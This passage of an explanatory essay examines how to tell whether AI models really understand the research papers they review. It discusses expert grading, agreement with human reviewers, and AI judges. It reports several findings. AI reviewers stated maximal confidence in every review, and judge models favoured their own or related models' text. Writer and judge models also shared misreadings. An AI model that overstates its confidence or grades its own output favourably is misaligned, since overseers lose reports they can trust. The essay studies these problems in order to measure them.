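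The best evidence for comprehension comes from criticisms that depend on two specific passages. In a physics paper on neural networks that represent the behaviour of electrons, GPT-5.2 identified a mismatch between the main formula and the written algorithm. The formula has separate factors for electrons of opposite spin, while the algorithm multiplies two identical factors. GPT-5.2 also used the paper's code to show why the difference mattered. No other reviewer, human or AI, raised the problem, and the expert admitted that they do not regularly check code because it takes too long. General knowledge of physics could not have revealed this mismatch, and correcting either passage would make the criticism wrong.

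In 28 comments the experts praised AI reviewers for inspecting code, and in 15 for catching inconsistencies between parts of a paper. The largest group of compliments, 45, was for statistical and methodological rigour, though some of that apparent rigour may be memorised style.

The three models also tended to make the same criticisms. One paper claimed that its method needed a thousand times less training data than a rival. Claude and Gemini both objected that nobody had tested the rival on the smaller dataset, and GPT-5.2 criticized the same comparison for a different reason. According to an automated count, two items from different AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for items from two humans. The models may agree because the flaw is real or because they have similar habits, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a flaw than agreement among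 independent reviewers.

### Agreement with human reviewers

Many studies use an easier test, checking whether a generated review agrees with the human ones. That test would count about 26% of the AI items as failures because they matched nothing in any human review of the same paper. But the scientists judged 82% of these unmatched items correct, almost the same share as for the items that did match.

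Agreement in ratings is the most common measure. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compares GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. The conference had accepted a third of these as talks and a third as posters, and rejected the rest. The three groups covered similar topics. All three models gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones, but none reliably rated the talks above the posters. Human reviewers did, with median ratings of 6.5 for talks and 5.3 for posters.

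The size of the first effect is harder to determine. The statistical test counts pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper in which the accepted paper got the higher rating. If the test used 200 accepted and 100 rejected papers, there would be 20,000 pairs, and the published counts would mean that the human reviewers were the worst at separating the groups, even though their p-value is by far the smallest. The counts and p-values are consistent if the test used only 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers. In that case, the accepted paper got the higher rating in about 79% of pairs for GPT-5.4, 75% for Claude, 69% for Gemini and 92% for the human reviewers, counting ties as half.

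The human reviewers had an advantage because the conference used their ratings to make the decisions. The models may have had some help too. The researchers had to remove the decisions from the PDFs, so the accepted papers were probably final versions that had been improved after review, and a model could tell accepted from rejected papers partly by their polish. The failure to separate talks from posters is weak evidence against comprehension, since organisers may choose talks for their broad interest as well as their quality.

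Missing comparisons with other methods were a more common criticism in the models' reviews, and the amount of computation required was a more common one in the human reviews. A reviewer can make either criticism out of habit or after reading carefully, so this difference does not show who understood the papers better.

Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, compared five models with human reviewers on 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. They measured agreement in ratings with Krippendorff's alpha:

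α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The table shows three of the models.

| Compared with human reviewers | ICLR | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Other human reviewers | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| OpenReviewer | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

GPT-5 agreed with the human reviewers about as well as they agreed with one another. The much smaller OpenReviewer did almost as well. Its extra training may have included some of the same reviews, and even if it didn't, a model can learn which papers reviewers like without learning to follow an argument. All the agreement values, including those between humans, are far below 0.667, a common threshold for reliable ratings.

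Żurawicki and colleagues also had the models rate papers under two prompts. GPT-5's two sets of ratings agreed fairly well, with an alpha of 0.76 for ICLR and 0.47 for NeurIPS. For the other four models, the two sets agreed no better than chance, or worse. Those models' ratings can't depend mainly on the paper if they change this much with the wording of the prompt.

Comparing criticisms instead of ratings is also difficult, because studies measure overlap differently. In *PRAIB*, GPT-5's reviews covered 93% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had named, but in the Nature study a single AI reviewer covered only about 27% of the human items. GPT-5 listed about ten weaknesses per paper, and a small model decided whether they covered the human ones. The Nature study allowed five items and counted a match only when both reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of the paper. Neither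 percentage therefore shows what share of the problems a model understood. The shuffled-pairs control would at least show how much of the 93% comes from remarks that fit other papers too.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Human reviewers often disagree, which limits what agreement with them can show. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) cites a correlation of only 0.14 between different reviewers' ratings of the same paper, from a subsample in work by Baumann and colleagues. Across all the ICLR reviews in that work, the correlation was 0.18. Hatzel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 in their own set of 984 submissions to a language-processing conference. Acceptance decisions vary too. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

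A simple model shows what this does to the test. Suppose each rating combines a judgment of the paper that reviewers share with a personal part that they don't, and that a language model's ratings are unrelated to the personal part. Then

r(model, reviewer) = r(model, shared judgment) × √r(reviewer, reviewer)

where r is a correlation. If two reviewers correlate at 0.14, the square root is about 0.37, so even a model that knew the shared judgment perfectly would correlate with a single reviewer at only 0.37. A crude model whose ratings correlated with the shared judgment at 0.5 would reach about 0.19. It would agree with a human reviewer better than a second human does, simply because it has no personal opinions to add noise. Since abstracts alone give models most of their agreement with human ratings, such a model might never need the experiments.

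Low agreement is equally weak evidence that a model did not understand the paper, because a specialist with an independent view may also disagree with most colleagues.

The ratings in *Review Arcade* illustrate both points. GPT-5.4 reached a correlation of 0.28, close to the human 0.31, but only with the best of five prompts and when compared with whichever human review was closest to its own. Its average over the five prompts was 0.18. Every model's ratings were also further from the human ratings, on average, than a constant guess of 2.5 on the scale from 1 to 5. Since that guess ignores the paper, doing better on this measure doesn't show better comprehension.

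Agreement with human reviews is also weaker evidence of comprehension when AI wrote parts of them, because the model may be agreeing with another model's text. Żurawicki and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 16.9% of reviews at leading AI conferences show signs of modification by AI.

### How often human reviewers misread papers

Human reviewers misread papers too, so the AI reviewers' incorrect items don't prove that they failed to understand the papers. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students in AI check 657 points from reviews of 40 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2023. The students found that 15.2% of the weaknesses reviewers listed rested on a false premise, and that the papers already answered 26.4% of the reviewers' questions. The reviews predate ChatGPT, so language models are unlikely to have caused the mistakes.

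In the Nature study, between 14% and 18% of the AI reviewers' items were incorrect. That is close to the 15.2% for weaknesses, but the two figures aren't quite comparable because the Nature scientists also rejected unclear criticisms and judged papers from other fields. The study's human baseline is a better comparison, since the same scientists graded both the human and AI reviews. The share of incorrect items ranged from about 8% for the top-rated human reviewers to 21% for the lowest-rated.

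A single misreading shows that a model failed on one passage. It does not justify concluding that the model understood nothing, just as an editor would not conclude this about a human reviewer. Misreadings are evidence of a broader problem if the model makes them much more often than competent reviewers do, or if they concern the paper's central claims.

### What a correct criticism leaves open

Expert grading largely rules out one rival explanation, that a confident tone fooled the grader, because an expert is likely to reject a false criticism even if it is well written. It does much less to rule out another, that the model relied on prior knowledge rather than on the paper. The scientists judged whether a criticism was correct and important, not whether the reviewer needed the paper to make it. For example, "The authors should validate the model on an independent group of patients" can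 be correct, significant and well supported for many medical papers.

Suppose, for illustration, that experts grade 60% of criticisms as fully positive when the reviewer understood the paper, and 40% when the reviewer knows the field but has read only the abstract. One fully positive criticism would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raise the probability that the reviewer understood the paper from 50% to 60%. A reviewer who had read only the abstract would almost never identify the mismatch between the physics paper's formula and its algorithm, so that criticism is much stronger evidence of comprehension than an average fully positive grade. To estimate how often abstract-only reviews earn fully positive grades, researchers could have a model write reviews from the abstract alone and mix them in with the others, without telling the experts which are which.

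The models may also have trained on the 82 papers and their human reviews, which the journals published together between January 2020 and October 2025. The researchers blocked four publishers' websites from the search tool, but the models could still use what they had learned in training. Some reviews did rely on knowledge that postdated the manuscript. Claude criticised a 2022 manuscript using an analysis from 2024, and the expert marked the item as incorrect because the authors could not have known of it. Whether Claude found the analysis by searching or remembered it, the criticism did not come from working through the paper.

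However, memorised reviews can't easily explain all the good criticism. The scientists rated 48% of the AI items with no human counterpart as fully positive, compared with 55% of those with one. A model that reproduced the published reviews would have produced few items without a counterpart, though it might have learned some of them from later papers. Comparing grades for papers published before and after each model's training cutoff would help show how much memory contributed.

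## Letting a model grade the review

Having experts check every criticism, as in the study of Nature-family papers, takes hundreds of hours, and each expert can judge only papers from their own subfield. A study with thousands of generated reviews can't hire enough specialists, and the people who run it often can't follow the papers themselves. They tend to use an AI judge instead, a language model that grades the reviews. Whether its grade is evidence of comprehension depends largely on whether it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the review.

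There are four common arrangements:

- The model states how confident it is in its own review.
- The model grades its review in the same session, with the conversation that produced the review still in its context window.
- The same model grades the review in a fresh session, without that conversation.
- A different model grades the review.

### When the writer and the judge share a misreading

Suppose a paper proves that an algorithm always finishes if the network it runs on has no loops. In one experiment, the algorithm also finishes on a network with loops. The two results are compatible, because the theorem covers only networks without loops. But a model reviewing the paper misreads "if" as "only if" and objects that the experiment disproves the theorem.

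The model then grades this review. It misreads the theorem again, finds the experiment at the place the review cites, and marks the criticism as correct, significant and well supported, though an expert would reject it at once. The model's agreement with its own review shows only that it reads the theorem the same way each time.

The value of the judge's approval depends on s, the probability that the judge shares the writer's misreading. Suppose a judge approves 90% of criticisms that fit its own reading of the paper and 10% of those that don't. If the writer and the judge both understood the theorem, the judge approves 90% of the time. If the writer misread it, then

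P(approval | misread) = 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s)

The table starts from even odds that the writer understood the theorem. All the figures are invented.

| Chance that the judge shares the misreading | Approval if the writer misread | Likelihood ratio | Chance of comprehension after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 30% | 34% | 2.6 | 73% |
| 60% | 58% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 90% | 82% | 1.1 | 52% |
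| 100% | 90% | 1 | 50% |

A fresh session or a different model makes the grade better evidence only if it lowers s.

### Stated confidence

Many review forms ask reviewers how confident they are. On ICLR's form, which *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reproduces, a 5 means that the reviewer is absolutely certain and checked the details carefully, and a 2 means it is "quite likely that you did not understand the central parts" of the paper. A model that filled in this field accurately would report its own failures of comprehension.

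All 751 AI reviews at the Agents4Science conference stated a confidence of 5 out of 5, while the human reviewers averaged 3.5, according to *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* (2026), an analysis that its author produced largely with AI tools. The conference, held in October 2025, was for papers with AI systems as their main authors. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, the organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), report that they received 315 submissions, rejected 62 as incomplete, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each review the other 253. That makes 759 reviews, eight more than the analysis counted, though the average scores in the two accounts match. The analysis also wrongly says that the models reviewed all 315 papers.

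The models gave the same confidence ratings even when their scores disagreed. On a scale of 1 to 6, one paper got a 1 from one model and a 6 from another, and on 49% of papers the highest and lowest scores were at least three points apart. Much of this gap comes from some models scoring more strictly than others (GPT-5 averaged 2.3 and Gemini 4.2), so it doesn't show that either model misread the papers. But a confidence rating that never changes is no evidence about comprehension, because its likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

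The uniform 5s may owe more to the conference's set-up than to the confidence the three models would normally state. The organisers don't discuss the confidence ratings in their account, and a default value in the form would produce the same data. In the comparison by Żurawicki and colleagues, which used the same five-point scale, GPT-5 practically never chose 5. It chose 4 in 97% of reviews under one prompt and 73% under another. Qwen chose 5 in 35% of reviews under the first prompt and 77% under the second. Still, all five models in that comparison almost never went below 3, while human reviewers did so in about 9% of reviews.

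Stated confidence also rises when a model receives more text, whether or not its judgement improves. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, had five open-weight models rate papers from the abstract and then from the full text. With the abstract, stated confidence ranged from about 50% to 100% of the maximum. With the full text, nearly all of it lay between 70% and 100%. The models' average distance from the human rating barely changed, from 3.05 to 2.99 points on a ten-point scale, and for one model it grew. (The abstract prompt asked about the paper's idea and the other about the whole paper, so the comparison isn't exact.)

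Akella and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model has to choose from. The median was 1.24 for one model and 1.35 for another, so the models usually put most of the probability on a single token. These values are low partly because the settings made the models always pick the most probable token. But they fit the idea that a model can predict the wording of a review with high confidence even when its scores are far off.

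A rating for each criticism would be more useful than one for the whole review, because experts could then check whether the model was calibrated. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the criticisms it is 80% sure of are correct.

### Checking in the same session or a fresh one

When a model grades its review in the same session, any earlier misreading is still in its context window, along with the reasoning built on it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites a study by Tsui of 14 open models without special training in reasoning. On average, they failed to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from someone else. This suggests that part of the problem is where the text appears, rather than the model's ability to recognise the error.

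A fresh session is an easy remedy to try. Song tested it with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 Korean texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. F1 combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of planted errors found.

| Review | What the model sees | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same session | Conversation and text | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | Conversation, text and first review | 21.7% |
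| Fresh session with the request | Original request and text | 23.8% |
| Fresh session | Text only | 28.6% |

The first version of the study reported that the fresh session with only the text beat all three alternatives. While reusing the data, Song found that 92% of the error descriptions in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that these were a model's unedited output and excluded the run. Only the advantage over a second review in the same session is now statistically significant. The original result also relied on the first of three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2%, compared with 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two.

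Even this narrower result may understate how many of the planted errors the fresh sessions caught. The program that matched reviews to the errors used Korean keywords. The same-session reviews were in Korean, but the fresh sessions wrote theirs in English.

The experiment is also only indirect evidence about grading reviews, because Opus planted the errors in separate sessions rather than making them while trying to understand something. If a theorem's wording usually leads the model to read "only if", a fresh session will probably misread it the same way, even without the earlier conversation. An experimenter can estimate s by asking ten fresh sessions what the theorem claims before showing them the review. If nine give the same wrong reading, another opinion from that model adds almost nothing.

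### Using a different model

A model from another company may have different tendencies. In a follow-up study, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed the same texts. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 32.1%, not significantly different from the 28.6% for Opus in a fresh session.

The two models found partly different errors. Together, one review by each found 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh reviews by Opus found 64. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, nearly as many as the mixed pair's 82, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining different models.

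Opus and GPT-5.4 also missed many of the same errors. Separately, they found 56 and 64. If their misses were independent, they would have had about 54 in common, but they had 65. Some errors are hard for any reader, so even two human reviewers would probably share more misses than chance predicts. Song also cites Kim and colleagues, who found on one collection of tests that when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A different model is therefore not as independent as the top row of the earlier table assumes.

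A different model can also reject a correct statement because of a gap in its own knowledge. By a rough keyword count, 187 of the different models' 1,995 false alarms in Song's study came from such gaps, and in 136 of these the model claimed that some feature or tool did not exist. At Agents4Science, too, a reviewer whose average score matches Gemini's gave one paper the lowest score and called GPT-5-2025-08-07, a model the paper cited, fictional. The model exists, and Żurawicki and colleagues used that exact version. *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* nevertheless praises the objection as a successful fact check. The AI tools used for the analysis apparently repeated the reviewer's mistake, although they came from different companies.

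### Models that favour their own text

Even a judge with no bias towards any author can grade a review wrongly if it and the reviewer misread the paper in the same way. Judges may also prefer text they wrote themselves. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models favoured their own news summaries, and that this preference was linked to how well they recognised their own writing. Early studies of this kind could not easily tell favouritism from good judgement, because a strong model's own answer is often better.

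Later studies checked the judge's choice against correct answers, but Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found that this was not enough. A judge that answered a question wrongly may also be unable to tell which answer is right, and may pick its own by chance. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

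self-preference = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

On one set of general requests, Llama 3.1 8B preferred its own worse answer with an average probability of 39%. It preferred other models' worse answers with a probability of about 32%, so only about 7 points were self-preference. The rest reflected uncertainty about which answer was better. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, such uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference effect.

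This makes self-evaluation look worse, even though it makes favouritism look less serious. Judges do badly on questions they failed to answer themselves, so a model that can't follow a theorem would be a poor judge of reviews that discuss it even if it had no preference for its own writing.

A smaller preference extends to related models. In 2025, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found such a family bias after adjusting for quality. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, then compared judges from four open-weight families on answers to general requests. No judge saw its own answers. To keep quality from distorting the result, they compared how different judges treated the same family's answers:

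family preference = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other judges

Judges from all four families gave their own family's answers more support than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Qwen's answers, for example, got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. Familiarity likely contributed, because text from their own family was easier for judges to predict, and adjusting for this removed 61% of the statistical effect.

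The order of the answers affected the judges' choices far more than model family did. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases. Anyone using a model to choose between two reviews should therefore run each comparison in both orders. Self-preference also varies by judge. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that also process images, found it relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and low in GPT-4o.

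### Judging how a review sounds

A model that grades a review without seeing the paper can't check the review against it. In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate the reasoning in 3,563 reviews. The model received each review's text, venue and rating, but not the paper. It looked for features such as specific evidence, refutable claims and a chain of reasoning. The review that misread the theorem has all of these. It cites a particular theorem and experiment, and draws a conclusion that would follow if its reading of the theorem were right.

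In that study, 101 reviews by an AI system averaged 3.50 out of 5 for reasoning, compared with 2.86 for human reviews. Chen and colleagues attribute 74% of the difference to length and venue. Their regression, as published, can't separate the effect of AI from that of venue, because all the AI reviews come from one source, which is treated as its own venue. The estimate for length doesn't have this problem. Among comparable reviews, one twice as long scored about a quarter point higher.

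In a better-controlled test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two reviews of each of 35 papers. Both were about 250 words long and had similar amounts of specific detail, but one centred on a falsifiable concern and the other made only minor requests. The review with the falsifiable concern got the higher score for 33 of the papers, so the judge responds to more than length and detail. However, nobody checked whether the concerns were correct, and models from the same family wrote and graded the reviews.

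The judge needs the paper, but having it may not be enough. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) uses a prompt that gives the judge both the paper and the review and has it assess whether the review shows an adequate understanding of the paper. One cue listed in the prompt is that the comments are detailed and specific to the paper, which is also true of the objection to the theorem. A better prompt would have the judge state what the theorem claims before reading the review, and then compare that statement with the review.

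Wording affects grades too. In *Judging a Review by its Cover*, Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) compared 674 human reviews with 4,044 language-model rewrites that kept the same judgements and arguments. Annotators checked 50 pairs, and in 94% of their answers they judged the two versions to be equivalent feedback for authors. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 23 of 29 measures of review quality still changed significantly. Rewriting raised a score for comprehensiveness by 0.38 points out of 5 and lowered one for analytical depth by 1.19 points out of 10. Polished prose therefore doesn't always get a higher grade, but a judge whose grades change when only the wording changes is measuring something besides comprehension.

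### Validating a judge against people

Researchers can still use AI judges, because they can measure how often a judge is wrong. Experts label a sample of review items, and researchers compare those labels with the judge's grades for the same items. If the judge agrees with the experts often enough, it can grade thousands more.

A useless judge can still have a high agreement rate, which is the share of items on which the judge and the experts agree. Suppose experts mark 80 of 100 items as correct, and two judges grade the same items.

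| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct items approved | 80 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Incorrect items rejected | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Agreement with experts | 80% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 80% | 68% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.5 |

Judge A approves everything and still agrees with the experts 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

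Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each approved its usual share of items but chose them at random. For judge B it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Judge A's approval has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence that an item is correct. Judge B's has a ratio of 2.25, meaning that judge B is 2.25 times as likely to approve a correct item as an incorrect one.

Human labels are also imperfect. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two researchers gave the same label to 266 of 400 pairs of answers (kappa 0.48). On those 266 pairs, the AI judges matched the human label 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common label.

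Agreement between judges, or between two runs of one judge, can't replace human labels. Chen and colleagues compared the labels that judges gave to the same reviews:

| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two runs | 84% | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 71% | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0.14 |

The top row shows that the judge is consistent, but a judge that misreads the same theorem every time would also be consistent. The bottom row shows that replacing a judge with a newer version can change most of its labels, so the new version needs its own validation.

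A judge that works on one model's reviews may also fail on another's. In the benchmark built from the Nature-family study, for example, the AI judge approved about as many of Gemini 3.0 Pro's review items as the experts had, but far more of GPT-5.2's than they had. Checking the judge's totals only on Gemini's reviews would not have revealed this problem.

One possible reason is that models make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose a judge catches 80% of false claims that the paper omits something, but only 20% of misread theorems. If 90% of one model's errors are false claims of omission and the rest are misread theorems, the judge catches 74% of that model's errors. For a model with the reverse proportions, it catches 26%. The judge may also share more misreadings with a closely related model, or respond differently to another model's style. Validation therefore needs a labelled sample of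 reviews from each model the judge will grade.

The sample should include convincing reviews that are known to be wrong. An experimenter can get them by changing "if" to "only if" in a copy of the paper, having a model review that copy, and giving the judge the review with the original paper. The judge should reject any criticism that depends on the change. But the experimenter chose this misreading, so the judge may not be prone to it. Misreadings that models made on their own, and that experts confirmed as errors, are a harder and more realistic test.

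Judges are more reliable when they don't have to work out the answer themselves. Those checking whether a review had caught an inserted contradiction received both the original and the altered paragraph, so they could recognise the error without finding it on their own.

### Critiques that a person can check

A model can also help a person grade without deciding the grade. In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained models to write critiques of summaries. In one test, some people wrote deliberately misleading summaries and others looked for the flaw. Those who saw a model's critiques found the intended flaw about 50% more often, in about the same time. In one summary, soldiers had taken a girl's mother. The critique corrected this to her father, which a reader could check in the text.

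Having a person check the critique against the paper avoids much of the circularity, because the person relies on the text rather than the model's verdict. A critic that read the theorem correctly could point out that the review has "only if" where the theorem has "if". Someone who couldn't follow the proof could still confirm this by reading the theorem's first line. A claim that an experiment is weak by the standards of its field is much harder for an outsider to check.

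The 2022 work also used summaries of texts that ordinary readers could follow, so the gain may be smaller for specialised papers. A model that misreads a paper in the same way as the review's writer is unlikely to criticise the error. People who check only the model's criticisms will miss such errors, so they also need to check some of the review items it accepted.
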